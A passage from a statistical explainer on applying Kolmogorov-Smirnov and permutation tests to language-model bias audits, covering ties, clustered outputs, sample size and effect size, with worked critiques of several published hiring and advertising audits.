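| Two-proportion test | 0.021 |

The standard formula gives the probability that a gap of 0.12 appears anywhere along two curves with 200 separate steps. A gap that size often arises by chance because there are many places where it can appear. A yes-or-no feature has only one such place, so a gap of 0.12 is much less likely to arise by chance. An auditor using the standard formula would therefore miss a difference that a basic test of proportions detects.

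A permutation test fixes this because reshuffling the group labels keeps the ties. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) notes that the test also works for data that are not continuous.

With 999 shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000, where k is the number of shuffles whose D is at least as large as the real one. It can therefore never be smaller than 0.001, and an auditor who needs a smaller p-value needs more shuffles. For the negotiation example, an auditor can calculate the result of every possible shuffle, which gives the 0.033 in the table. The two-proportion test gives a slightly smaller value because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve.

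The error is smaller when a feature has more possible values, but it can still be large. In an example from the R documentation, one sample is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and the other is 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6. D is 3/7, and the exact p-value that allows for ties is 0.24. Counting the orderings as if there were no ties gives 0.55.

Ignoring ties can make the p-value too large, but not too small. The manual page RDocumentation's *KS2sample*, for an R function that handles ties, describes the p-value that ignores them as an upper bound on the true one. If an audit ignored ties and still rejected the null hypothesis, ties are no reason to doubt the rejection. If it found no significant difference, the correct p-value might have been below 0.05. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes the same problem in radiation sensor data, where sorting the energy readings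 into bins created ties and made the p-values too large, and again proposes a permutation test.

RDocumentation recommends the upper bound when the underlying quantity is continuous and the ties come only from rounding. If a model offers exactly $80,000 to 40 applicants, the ties are part of its behaviour, not the result of rounding a more precise figure, so the permutation p-value is the right one.

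Default settings can greatly affect the p-value when values are tied. R's exact p-value allows for ties, but the large-sample formula it switches to at 100 outputs per group does not. For the negotiation feature, R would return a correct p-value with 99 outputs per group but 0.47 with 100. An auditor can avoid this by requesting an exact or simulated p-value. SciPy's documentation describes its test as one for continuous data, and none of SciPy's p-value settings is meant for ties.

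Some researchers now report both a large-sample and a permutation p-value for each KS test, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) does for features of 50 outputs per group. Reporting both is sensible because the values can include many ties. In one of the paper's sets of 50 values, about three-quarters or more were zero.

### A trial with known differences

One way to check whether the KS test works on text features is to use it where the right answer is known. Alden Dima and three colleagues did this in *You've Changed*, comparing language models instead of demographic groups. They wanted to help software developers notice when a company replaces the model behind a service without telling anyone.

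They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. The models ranged from text-ada-001, a small early one, to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For each text they calculated about a dozen features:

- word count, the number of long words and the number of common verbs
- Flesch Reading Ease
- two measures of vocabulary range
- four LIWC scores, including Clout and Authentic
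- a sentiment score from VADER, a program that combines a dictionary with five rules
- perplexity, as measured by the older model GPT-2

They began with a placebo comparison, meaning a test of two sets of outputs with no real difference between them. They split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared perplexity. They then compared different models, and finally mixtures in which they had replaced some of one model's texts with another's:

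| Perplexity compared between | Texts per sample | D | Rejected at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves from the same model | 11,000 | 0.008 to 0.015 | 0 of 5 |
| Two different models | 22,000 | 0.183 to 0.516 | 4 of 4 |
| Mixtures 1 percentage point apart | 22,000 | 0.003 and 0.004 | 0 of 2 |
| Mixtures 4 or 5 points apart | 22,000 | 0.015 to 0.020 | 4 of 4 |

The method worked most clearly when comparing different models, where the gaps were at least 12 times as large as any gap between two halves of the same model's outputs. The placebo result is encouraging but weak evidence, because five tests are too few to measure a false positive rate. A test that wrongly rejected 20 percent of the time would still pass all five about a third of the time.

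The choice of feature mattered too. With 8,800 texts per model, word count and the number of long words reliably separated the models, but Flesch scores, Clout and Authentic did not separate some pairs. The count of common verbs still did not separate some pairs with 22,000 texts per model. An auditor who tested only verbs could therefore have missed a real difference between models, and could miss one between demographic groups in the same way.

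In the mixtures, tests on word count could consistently detect a change in as little as 3 percent of the texts. This result needs careful interpretation because the two samples in each comparison shared most of their texts. Dima and colleagues replaced a few texts and kept the rest, but the KS test assumes separate samples, each with its own random variation. Texts that appear in both samples raise both curves equally, so their effects cancel out.

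The reported gaps fit this explanation closely. The perplexity distributions of the two models in the mixtures differed by D = 0.365. Replacing 1 percent of the texts should therefore move the curve by about 0.01 × 0.365, or 0.004, and replacing 4 percent should move it by 0.015. The gaps in the table are almost exactly these sizes, with very little added by chance. For one of the 1 percent changes the p-value was 0.995, so two separate samples of the same mixture would almost always have differed by more.

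The overlap also made some of the failures inevitable. With 22,000 texts per sample, the test rejects only if D is above about 0.013. If 99 percent of the texts are the same in both samples, D cannot exceed 0.01, so the test could not have detected a 1 percent change with any feature. An auditor therefore can't use the mixture results to determine how small a difference between groups the test would detect. Outputs for two groups are separate samples, and chance would sometimes hide a 3 percent change and sometimes exaggerate it.

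### The slogan audit

In their audit of advertising slogans, Yilmaz and Ashqar applied the KS test directly to demographic groups, using dictionary counts as the features. Their prompts, run at a temperature of 1, had the form "Create a marketing slogan for a savings product targeting a female individual". Apart from the "any individual" baseline, they named 16 groups defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education, so Yilmaz and Ashqar were explicitly asking for text tailored to a group.

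The four dictionaries contain words and phrases such as these:

| Dictionary | Examples |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | empower, confidence, success, thrive |
| Financial | savings, wealth, investment, no fees |
| Benefits and features | secure, rewards, cashback, mobile app |
| Personalization | tailored, unique, family, retirement, elite |

These dictionaries show several of the problems with scorers. The financial list includes "savings", which is in the prompt. Of the 17 example slogans that Yilmaz and Ashqar print, 11 contain it, so the financial count partly measures whether a slogan repeats the name of the product. The personalization list includes "individual", which is in many of the prompts, and terms that name audiences, such as "newlyweds", "retirees" and "single parents". A slogan can therefore score higher just by mentioning the people it is for. Some words, including "growth" and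 "tailored", are on two lists, so a difference in one word can show up as a difference in two themes.

The lists also miss some of the most obviously gendered language. The example slogan for men is "Savings made easy, man-style!" and the one for women begins "Savings made beautiful." None of the four lists contains "easy", "man-style" or "beautiful". The two slogans' counts on these lists differ only because the women's slogan later includes "Empowering".

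Yilmaz and Ashqar analysed the counts in two ways. The first was a "relative bias" percentage for each group and dictionary. The figures for gender are:

| Audience | Empowerment | Financial | Benefits | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |
| Female | 14.0% | 5.71% | 5.92% | 4.02% |
| Non-binary | 3.5% | 1.43% | 1.48% | 1.01% |

In every column, the figure for women is four times the figure for men, and the figures for men and non-binary people are identical. The three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2 in all four columns, and the three income groups are in the ratio 6:3:1. Within a column, the formula divides every group's word count by the same numbers, so the word counts should have these ratios too. It is very hard to believe that slogans for women contained four times as many words as those for men in each of the four categories (empowerment,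 financial, benefit and personalization), because separate counts of different words would not normally match like this. The paper does not explain the pattern.

The sizes of the figures don't fit the formula either, which divides a group's count by the number of terms in the dictionary and then by the total count for all groups. The empowerment dictionary has 34 terms, and no group's count can be larger than the total, so no figure in that column should exceed 1/34, or 2.9 percent, but the figure for women is 14 percent.

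The second analysis consisted of 64 KS tests against the baseline. The results section describes cumulative curves for these comparisons, but there are no D values or p-values in the text or tables. Readers therefore cannot tell which differences were significant, how large they were, or whether the calculation allowed for ties, which are bound to occur in word counts of short slogans.

What Yilmaz and Ashqar write about the curves also contradicts their table:

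| Comparison | In the table | In the description of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Financial terms, women and men | More for women | More for men |
| Benefit terms, women and men | More for women | More for men |
| Financial terms, low and high incomes | More for low incomes | More for high incomes |
| Benefit terms, youngest and older groups | Most for ages 18 to 25 | Fewer for ages 18 to 25 |

Misreading the curves could explain some of this, because a higher cumulative curve means *fewer* words and is easy to read backwards. It cannot explain all of it, because the table and the curves both show that women's slogans had more empowerment terms.

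The printed examples suggest that ChatGPT wrote different slogans for men and women, but the published figures don't establish which themes differed, by how much, or in some cases in which direction. To settle that, readers would need the word counts for each slogan, which would let them recompute D and a permutation p-value.

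## What counts as an independent observation

The p-value from a KS test is valid only if every feature value is an independent draw, both within each group and between the groups. The count of 252 orderings for ten replies relied on this, because the orderings are not equally likely if some replies tend to have similar scores for a reason other than chance.

Whether outputs count as independent observations depends on what the auditor is comparing. Suppose an auditor asks a model for a salary 1,000 times with the name Emily and 1,000 times with the name Lakisha. The software makes new random choices for each answer, so the answers are independent draws from two distributions, one for each prompt. A KS test can show that these distributions differ. But if the auditor wants to compare White women's names with Black women's names, the sample contains only one name from each group. *Do Large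 Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) points out that with one name per group, an effect of the particular name can't be separated from an effect of the group.

### How audits lose independence

Outputs form a cluster when they resemble one another because they share a prompt, a name or a document. Repeated answers to one prompt are the simplest case. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people, which makes the results look much more precise than they are.

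Answers to different prompts can also form a cluster if the prompts use the same name. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that models described identical résumés differently depending on the name, with no consistent disadvantage for any group. Answers about the same document can also cluster, since a strong résumé tends to get high salary offers under any name.

In the extreme case, suppose a model at temperature 0 offers Emily $80,000 every time and Lakisha $80,500 every time. With 100 answers for each name, D is 1 and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹, but the auditor has learned only two numbers. The auditor can run a few repeats to check whether the answers vary. If they don't, more repeats add no information.

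The time of each request can matter too. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) questions whether repeated requests to a model are draws from one stable distribution. If an auditor runs one group's prompts in the morning and the other's at night, any change in the model's behaviour between those times will look like a difference between the groups. Shuffling both groups' prompts together and sending them in random order prevents this.

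Biologists call the mistake of treating clustered data as independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent. In an audit, ignoring the clusters usually hides real differences if both groups get the same prompts, but produces false positives if each name belongs to only one group.

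### When both groups get the same prompts

In a paired design, each document produces one output for each group. Suppose a model scores 100 résumés, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and 80 of them get the same score both times. Those 80 scores raise both curves equally, so D cannot exceed 0.20, which is the smallest D at which the ordinary KS test rejects with samples of 100. The test would therefore reject only if, among the other 20 résumés, every score for one gender were higher than every score for the other.

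A paired test can detect much less extreme differences. If the man's version scored higher for 18 of those 20 résumés, the p-value would be 0.0004, because a fair coin flipped 20 times would give a split at least that lopsided only about four times in 10,000.

The KS test can take account of the pairing if the auditor gets the p-value from a permutation test that swaps labels within pairs:

1. Calculate D from the real data.
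2. For each résumé, flip a coin. If it lands heads, swap the labels "man" and "woman" on that résumé's two scores.
3. Recalculate D.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the share of results with a D at least as large as the real one, counting the real data as one of the results.

This works because, if the name makes no difference, each pair of scores would be just as likely with its labels swapped.

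However, swapping labels does not make D sensitive to small, consistent differences. In the earlier example of 120 résumés with a constant $1,000 gap, D is 1/120 for every assignment of labels, so the p-value is 1. If the auditor first subtracts each résumé's average offer, D is 1, and only two of the 2¹²⁰ possible assignments give a value that large.

Subtracting each résumé's average output makes the p-values from the ordinary KS formula too small. When each résumé has two versions, the adjusted values are mirror images, such as +$500 and −$500, so they are not independent. With 100 résumés and no true difference, D would reach 0.20 about 9 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for independent samples. The error shrinks as more versions of each résumé contribute to the average. Computing the p-value by randomly swapping group labels within pairs avoids the error.

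Ignoring the pairing can also cause false positives when a model ranks candidates side by side. Ranking one candidate higher means ranking another lower, which pushes the groups' results apart even if the model has no preference between the groups.

Pairing helps only if every group is tested on the same documents. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested new wordings of their prompts on part of their data, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower in the raw ratings. But the Black names had been placed on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. When they compared the names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

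Young and Matthews also matched the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. They asked models to assess patients' pain and decide on treatment, and compared each patient with a White man who had the same case and seed. As a useful placebo comparison, they measured how often a model changed its answer when they reran the same prompt. In their larger study, of 24 model configurations, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

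### When each name belongs to one group

In a nested design, each name appears in only one group. If the model happens to give high scores to one name, all the outputs for that name raise its group's scores, and the other group has no outputs for the same name to offset them.

Suppose an auditor uses five names per group and collects 200 outputs for each name. The within-name correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the feature that comes from differences between names in the same group. If there are n outputs in a group and m for each name, they contain about as much information as this number of independent outputs:

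effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.02 reduces the 1,000 outputs in each group to the equivalent of 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.02), or about 200, independent outputs. The 5 percent threshold for D therefore rises from about 0.06 to about 0.14. When the groups are alike, D for two independent samples of 200 exceeds 0.06 about 80 percent of the time, so an auditor who used the lower threshold would usually report a difference that didn't exist.

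These figures are a rough guide because they assume the correlation is equally strong at every point in the distribution. If each name only shifts its answers slightly up or down, the correct threshold is between 0.06 and 0.14. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), in *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, show that the threshold depends on the form of the dependence, so no single table covers every case. When they simulated data in which each value depended on earlier ones, as stock returns do, the usual KS formula gave p-values that were much too small.

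Collecting more outputs for the same names hardly helps. With the same correlation of 0.02:

| Names per group | Outputs per name | Total outputs per group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 201 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 244 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 725 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If outputs for the same name have an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the effective sample size for five names stays below 5/0.02, or 250, however many outputs the auditor collects. Spreading 1,000 outputs over 50 names instead of five more than triples the effective sample size.

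More outputs per name can even make false positives more common. Ruszczycki, Szepesi and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling issues in quantitative analysis of dendritic spines morphology*, demonstrated this with simulated measurements of tiny structures on nerve cells. They created two groups of four animals with no real difference between the groups, and made the animals vary by multiplying all of an animal's measurements by the same random factor close to 1. They then pooled each group's measurements and ran a KS test at a significance level of 0.001. The false positive rate rose rapidly once the typical variation between animals passed a threshold between 5 and 15 percent. The threshold was lower with 60 measurements per animal than with 15, because larger samples let the test detect smaller differences, including accidental ones between animals or, with language-model outputs, between names.

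The best remedy is to use many names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each combination of race and gender, each on at most 12 résumés. They also gave every group the same 2,484 résumés, so they could compare groups within each résumé. Average salary estimates were 1 to 3 percent higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role. A few unusual names could not have caused this. But the versions also described men and women in different words, and further tests showed that this wording accounted for part of the gap.

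### Shuffling names instead of outputs

If an audit has only a few names, a permutation test can still give a valid p-value. The auditor has to shuffle labels at the level where the demographic cue was assigned, which here is the name. For five names per group:

1. Calculate D from all 1,000 outputs in each group.
2. Choose five of the ten names to form a new group A. The other five form group B. Keep all 200 outputs for each name together.
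3. Recalculate D.
4. Do this for all 252 ways of choosing five names from ten.
5. The p-value is the share of the 252 results with a D at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling individual outputs would be wrong because it would spread each name's outputs across both groups. Differences between names would largely cancel out in the shuffled data but not in the real data, so the real D would look unusually large. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that only rearrangements that preserve the dependence between observations should be used. An auditor can follow it without knowing how strong the correlation is.

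Swapping the two groups gives the same D, so at least two of the 252 assignments match the real result and the p-value cannot be below 2/252, or about 0.008. The minimum depends on the number of names, not the number of outputs:

| Names per group | Possible assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

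An auditor needs at least four names per group to get a significant result from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level. Young and Matthews used two names per group, which is enough to notice when the outputs for one name differ from those for the other but too few for this test.

If names differ in more than one way, the auditor should shuffle labels only among names that are otherwise alike. Vohra and Ravikiran had five names for each combination of race and gender. To compare Black and White names without mixing in gender, an auditor could shuffle race labels separately among the ten men's names and the ten women's names. By Winkler and colleagues' counting rule, there are 252 possible assignments for each gender, or 252 × 252 = 63,504 in total.

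Averaging the outputs for each name and running an ordinary KS test on the averages is simpler than shuffling whole names, and it is valid if the names are independent. But averaging can hide a difference in spread between the groups, which a test that shuffles whole names can still detect because it keeps the individual outputs.

*Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank* (2017) describes another way to account for clusters, using tests of whether one group's values tend to be higher. In simulations with 20 clusters per group, up to ten values per cluster and a small true difference, one of these tests detected the difference 47 percent of the time when the correlation within clusters was 0.1, but only 14 percent of the time when it was 0.9. Its false positive rate stayed near 5 percent in both cases. These tests control false positives, but they can't make up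 for the lack of new information in highly correlated outputs.

### Tests on similarity scores

Some auditors compare whole answers instead of giving each one a score. They measure how similar each answer is to every other, then check whether answers for the same group are more alike than answers for different groups. This creates a new kind of dependence among the similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many of them.

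*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called FiSCo. To compare two answers, a language model breaks each into claims and checks which ones the other answer supports. The similarity score is the share of supported claims. With k answers per group, there are k² scores between groups and k(k − 1) within groups. FiSCo compares the two averages with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances but assumes that the scores are independent.

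FiSCo's strength is that it compares meaning. In one example, a woman gets advice to take a master's degree in computer science and a man gets advice to take one in engineering management. A common similarity measure rates these similarly worded sentences 0.95 out of 1, while FiSCo rates them 0.27. Xu and colleagues also asked people which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third. FiSCo's scores matched their choices 80 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best alternative.

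In their audit, Xu and colleagues used ten names per group at temperature 0, which avoids counting repeated answers as new evidence. Their statistical test is less convincing. The 20 answers produce 190 similarity scores, and the t-test treats these as independent observations even though each answer affects 19 of them.

FiSCo's own validation shows that the method often finds differences that aren't there. The validation tested whether FiSCo could tell which sets of ten answers came from the same persona. It separated different personas about 75 percent of the time, but it also reported a difference for 33 to 37 percent of the pairs of sets from the same persona. At a significance level of 0.05, this should have happened for about 5 percent of those pairs.

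Xu and colleagues do not explain the excess, and the shared answers may not be the main cause. With ten answers per group, each answer contributes to 10 of the 100 scores between groups and 9 of the 90 within groups. One unusual answer therefore lowers both averages by about the same amount, and most of its effect cancels out. Answers in the same set may instead have resembled each other because of how the model generated them.

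In its audit, FiSCo reported significant differences in 5 to 37 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the comparison was by age, gender or race. The validation used different prompts, so its error rate may not apply exactly to the audit. But if that rate is even roughly right, false positives could account for all of these findings.

Rauba and colleagues avoid the problem by shuffling the answers themselves. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, takes k answers to an original prompt and k to a changed one. It converts each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates one set of similarity scores among the answers to the original prompt, and another between those answers and the answers to the changed prompt. Finally, it measures how far apart the two sets of scores are using Jensen–Shannon divergence, though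 D would also work.

To get a p-value, they pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two new groups, and recalculate both sets of similarity scores. They do not shuffle the scores themselves, because those are correlated. An auditor could use the same test with FiSCo without any new model calls, by reusing the 190 similarity scores for each new division of the 20 answers.

Rauba and colleagues tried their method on a healthcare question by adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests on medical roles was significant, and five of the eight on other roles were. The smaller models did not show this pattern.

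The results also depended on the embedding model. In repeat experiments with three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects, including the medical ones, whose effects were small. A valid p-value therefore shows only that the chosen similarity measure detected a change.

Each of these tests compares answers to one pair of prompts. To draw a conclusion about groups, the auditor would need several names for each group and would have to shuffle the names between groups, keeping all the answers for each name together.

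### These prompts, or prompts like them

What an auditor shuffles determines how widely the result applies. Suppose the auditor writes ten hiring prompts and collects 100 answers per group for each. In seven prompts, the model recommends an interview for 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men. In the other three, the figures are reversed. Overall, the model recommends interviews for 54 percent of women and 46 percent of men, so D is 0.08.

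If the auditor treats the 1,000 answers in each group as independent, the KS formula gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is good evidence that the model favours women across *these ten prompts*. The auditor could instead treat the prompt as the unit and swap the labels on all of a prompt's answers together. Of the 1,024 possible arrangements, 352 give a D of at least 0.08, so the p-value is 0.34. This is little evidence that the model would favour women in *other prompts like these*.

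An employer who will use exactly those ten prompts needs the first answer, while a regulator who wants to know how the model behaves in hiring in general needs the second. Ignoring shared prompts usually only reduces power, but when the effect of a name varies from prompt to prompt, many responses to a few prompts can make an accidental majority look like a general pattern.

The effect of a name can vary with the wording of the prompt. In the ChatGPT example from Eloundou and colleagues, changing "5" to "some" removed the difference between Ashley and Anthony. No number of answers to the first wording would have revealed this. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to base their sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of answers.

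Even when the unit of observation is right, extending a result to other prompts assumes that the tested prompts are a fair sample of them. Auditors usually write their own prompts and choose names that strongly signal a group, so neither is a random sample of what real users type. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their audit has only 12 applications for each type of decision and five names for each combination of race and gender. They also limit their pooled estimates to the five models they tested, because sending thousands of requests does not add to the number of models sampled.

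## Sample size and the size of a difference

The number of independent outputs determines how large D must be before the KS test rejects the null hypothesis. For two groups with n outputs each, the threshold at the 0.05 level is about 1.92/√n, so reducing the threshold to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many outputs.

| Outputs per group | Threshold for D | Average D if the groups are alike | Shift in bell-shaped data that gives a D at the threshold |
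|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.6 standard deviations |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| 22,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.03 |

The threshold for 14 is exact, and the others come from the large-sample formula. That formula is safe for large audits. Wei and Dudley proved that for two equal groups of at least 458 outputs each, the approximate p-value 2·exp(−nD²) is never smaller than the exact one.

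The first row matches the sentiment study by Guidetti and Ryan, who had 14 answers per racial category from each model and analysed them with a different test. The models' answers about Europeans and Indigenous Australians differed by about 0.63 standard deviations. A KS test on a single model's answers would usually miss a real difference of that size.

Very small samples also limit the values D can take. With 14 outputs per group, D can only be a multiple of 1/14. A D of 7/14 has an exact p-value of 0.059 and a D of 8/14 has one of 0.019, so a test at the 0.05 level has an actual false positive rate of 1.9 percent, which reduces its power. Adding one output to one of the groups gives D many more possible values. Boyerinas (2016), in *Determining the Statistical Power of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov…*, used sample sizes that differed by one for this reason. An auditor who does the same needs exact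 p-values, because the large-sample formula is poor for small unequal samples. *A New ECDF Two-Sample Test Statistic* (2020) reports that the formula's p-values are very conservative in smallish samples and that the test has substantially more power without them.

Printed tables of thresholds are not always a safe substitute for calculating the exact p-value. The table in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) lists five outputs per group as too few to reject the null hypothesis whatever the result, but the exact p-value is 0.008 when every output in one group of five is higher than every output in the other.

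### How a shift in the average becomes a D

Suppose the salary offers for two groups both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of $10,000, and one group's average is $2,000 higher, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. The cumulative curves are furthest apart midway between the two averages. In the group with the lower average, 54 percent of offers fall below that point, compared with 46 percent in the other group, so D is about 0.08.

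The threshold falls to 0.08, the size of the true gap, at roughly 580 outputs per group. The power at that sample size is about 80 percent. It would be 50 percent if the curves were far apart at only one value, because the gap in a sample is as likely to be above its true value as below it. But with two bell curves, the gap stays within a tenth of its maximum across the middle third of the offers, and the test rejects if chance pushes the gap over the threshold anywhere in that range.

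Simulations by Boyerinas support this. Each setting was simulated with 10,000 pairs of samples, and each pair was tested at a lenient significance level of 0.2. The test needed 52 observations per group to reach 80 percent power for a shift of half a standard deviation, and 28 for a shift of 0.7 standard deviations. The break-even sizes at that significance level are about 59 and 31, so the test had slightly more than 80 percent power at break-even.

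A theoretical result supports this for the 0.05 level. Klotz, in *Asymptotic Efficiency of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, found that for small shifts in bell-shaped data, the test's efficiency relative to a t-test, which compares averages, approaches 2/π, or 0.64, as the significance level becomes stricter. A t-test needs 393 outputs per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80 percent power. Dividing 393 by 0.64 gives a little over 600 per group for the KS test, which is close to the break-even size.

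An auditor rarely knows the shape of the difference beforehand, so planning for the break-even size is risky. If the groups' cumulative distributions differ by 0.08 at a single value and hardly at all elsewhere, the auditor needs about 1,000 outputs per group for 80 percent power.

### Small samples exaggerate D

Even if a model treats two groups identically, D averages about 1.2/√n, where n is the number of outputs sampled from each group. An auditor therefore can't compare raw D values from samples of different sizes.

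A smaller D can be much stronger evidence of a difference if it comes from a larger sample. Suppose an auditor tests one model with 25 outputs per group and gets a D of 0.20, then tests another with 1,000 per group and gets 0.08. The first result has a p-value of 0.71, and its D is less than the average that chance alone would produce with 25 outputs per group. The second result has a p-value of 0.003.

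The same problem can arise within one audit. If a model often refuses to answer about one group and the auditor drops the refusals, that group's sample is smaller and its D against the baseline will tend to be larger, even if the remaining answers are no different.

The simplest remedy is to make the sample sizes equal. The auditor can draw 25 outputs per group at random from the larger audit, calculate D, repeat this many times and compare the average with the 0.20 from the smaller audit. This makes the comparison fair, but 25 outputs per group are still little evidence about the first model. Subtracting the average chance value from each D is less reliable, because chance inflates D more when the true gap is near zero than when it is large.

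### Large samples make trivial differences significant

With 22,000 outputs per group, a gap of 1.3 percentage points is enough for a significant result. Dima and colleagues tested that many texts and rejected the null hypothesis at a D of 0.015. A gap that small can be real but have no practical importance.

This was the starting point for *Investigating Statistical vs. Practical Significance of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Two-Sample Test* (Larson, 2018), a master's thesis about soil salinity in North Dakota. The thesis examines data sets of 2,917 to 15,906 readings of how well the soil conducted electricity, recorded by a machine pulled across fields. When researchers used KS tests to check whether the readings at a site had changed over time, every test rejected the null hypothesis.

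To find out whether sample size was responsible, Larson drew random samples from one site's readings, added a constant to one of them, and counted how often the test rejected. At one site, the power to detect the smallest shift, a tenth of the site's standard deviation, was close to 100 percent with samples of 500, so a rejection was almost certain with several thousand readings. Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because neighbouring readings in a field probably resemble each other, and this dependence can also cause false positives.

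The simulations also show that the same shift, measured in standard deviations, can be easy or hard to detect. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, power was above 80 percent with samples of only 50 at one site, but below 70 percent with samples of 1,000 at another. With bell-shaped data, reaching 80 percent would take samples of about 2,300. Larson attributes the difference between the sites to the first site's larger variance, but that can't be right, because multiplying every reading by ten would make the variance 100 times larger and leave D unchanged.

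The shape of the data is a better explanation. When one group's values all move up by the same amount, the gap at any point is the share of values that cross it. The readings at the first site had a standard deviation larger than their mean, which suggests many low readings packed closely together and a long tail of high ones. The tail inflates the standard deviation, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is large compared with the differences among the low readings, and it moves many of them past the same point.

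Language models can produce an extreme version of this. If 40 percent of a model's salary offers to one group are exactly $80,000, and its offers to another group follow the same pattern but are all $1 lower, D is at least 0.40. The number of outputs needed to detect a difference depends on D, so an auditor can't work it out from the difference in averages alone.

Boyerinas gives another example with two pairs of exponential distributions, which have many small values and a long tail. One pair has means of 0.2 and 1.2, and the other has means of 4 and 5. The means differ by 1 in both pairs, but D is about 0.58 for the first and 0.08 for the second. If reply lengths were distributed like this, a 20-word difference in mean length would be much easier to detect when replies are short than when they are long.

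### A hiring audit with 3,000 offers per gender

The hiring audit by Gerszberg and colleagues is a large audit that reports p-values without effect sizes. It used 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 industries, and signalled gender in two ways. One experiment used 25 common men's names and 25 common women's names. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Riley, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". Combining 25 names with 120 résumés gave 3,000 answers to each question for each gender.

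The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of LLaMA 2, in versions from 2023 and early 2024, all run at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 took part only in the pronoun experiment because of its cost. The questions about hiring, rating and salary went to each model in separate requests, and Gerszberg and colleagues used a different test for each:

- a chi-square test for hiring decisions
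- a Wilcoxon test for ratings from 1 to 10
- a KS test for the adjusted salaries

Every question was run with four versions of the prompt: a baseline, one that asked for reasons, one that told the model to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and one that did both.

The models generally favoured women in hiring and ratings but men in pay. With one of the modified prompts, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. Candidates with "they/them" pronouns generally got the highest ratings. All the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The largest pay gap was in Mistral's answers for consulting jobs, where it offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. But that figure is the most extreme from hundreds of combinations of model, prompt and industry, and is based on only five résumés. Across all industries, the gap was less than 3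 cents.

Gerszberg and colleagues report 108 KS p-values for salaries, uncorrected for the number of tests, and no values of D. The smallest p-value for men and women under the baseline prompt is 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Converting it with the formula for equal samples gives D = √(ln(2/p)/3,000), or about 0.12. This step only reverses the arithmetic, so it recovers D even if clustering by résumé or name makes the p-value itself unreliable. The same calculation for the other models gives these gaps between men's and women's salaries under the baseline prompt:

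| Model | D with stated pronouns | D with gendered names |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.120 | 0.084 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Mistral | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4 | 0.029 | not run |
| Gemini | 0.029 | 0.025 |

The threshold for 3,000 outputs per group is 0.035. The gap exceeds it for five of the seven models tested with pronouns, but for only two of the six tested with names. Every model included in both experiments shows a larger gap with pronouns, so the size of the effect depends on how the auditor signals gender.

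A p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ is strong evidence that the two distributions differ, but it does not mean that they are far apart. At the offer level where they differ most, the share of men's adjusted offers above that level was 12 percentage points larger than the share of women's (D = 0.12). If the offers were bell-shaped, this would be a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 100 offers per gender, the same D would have had a p-value of 0.47.

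### A bias score built from p-values

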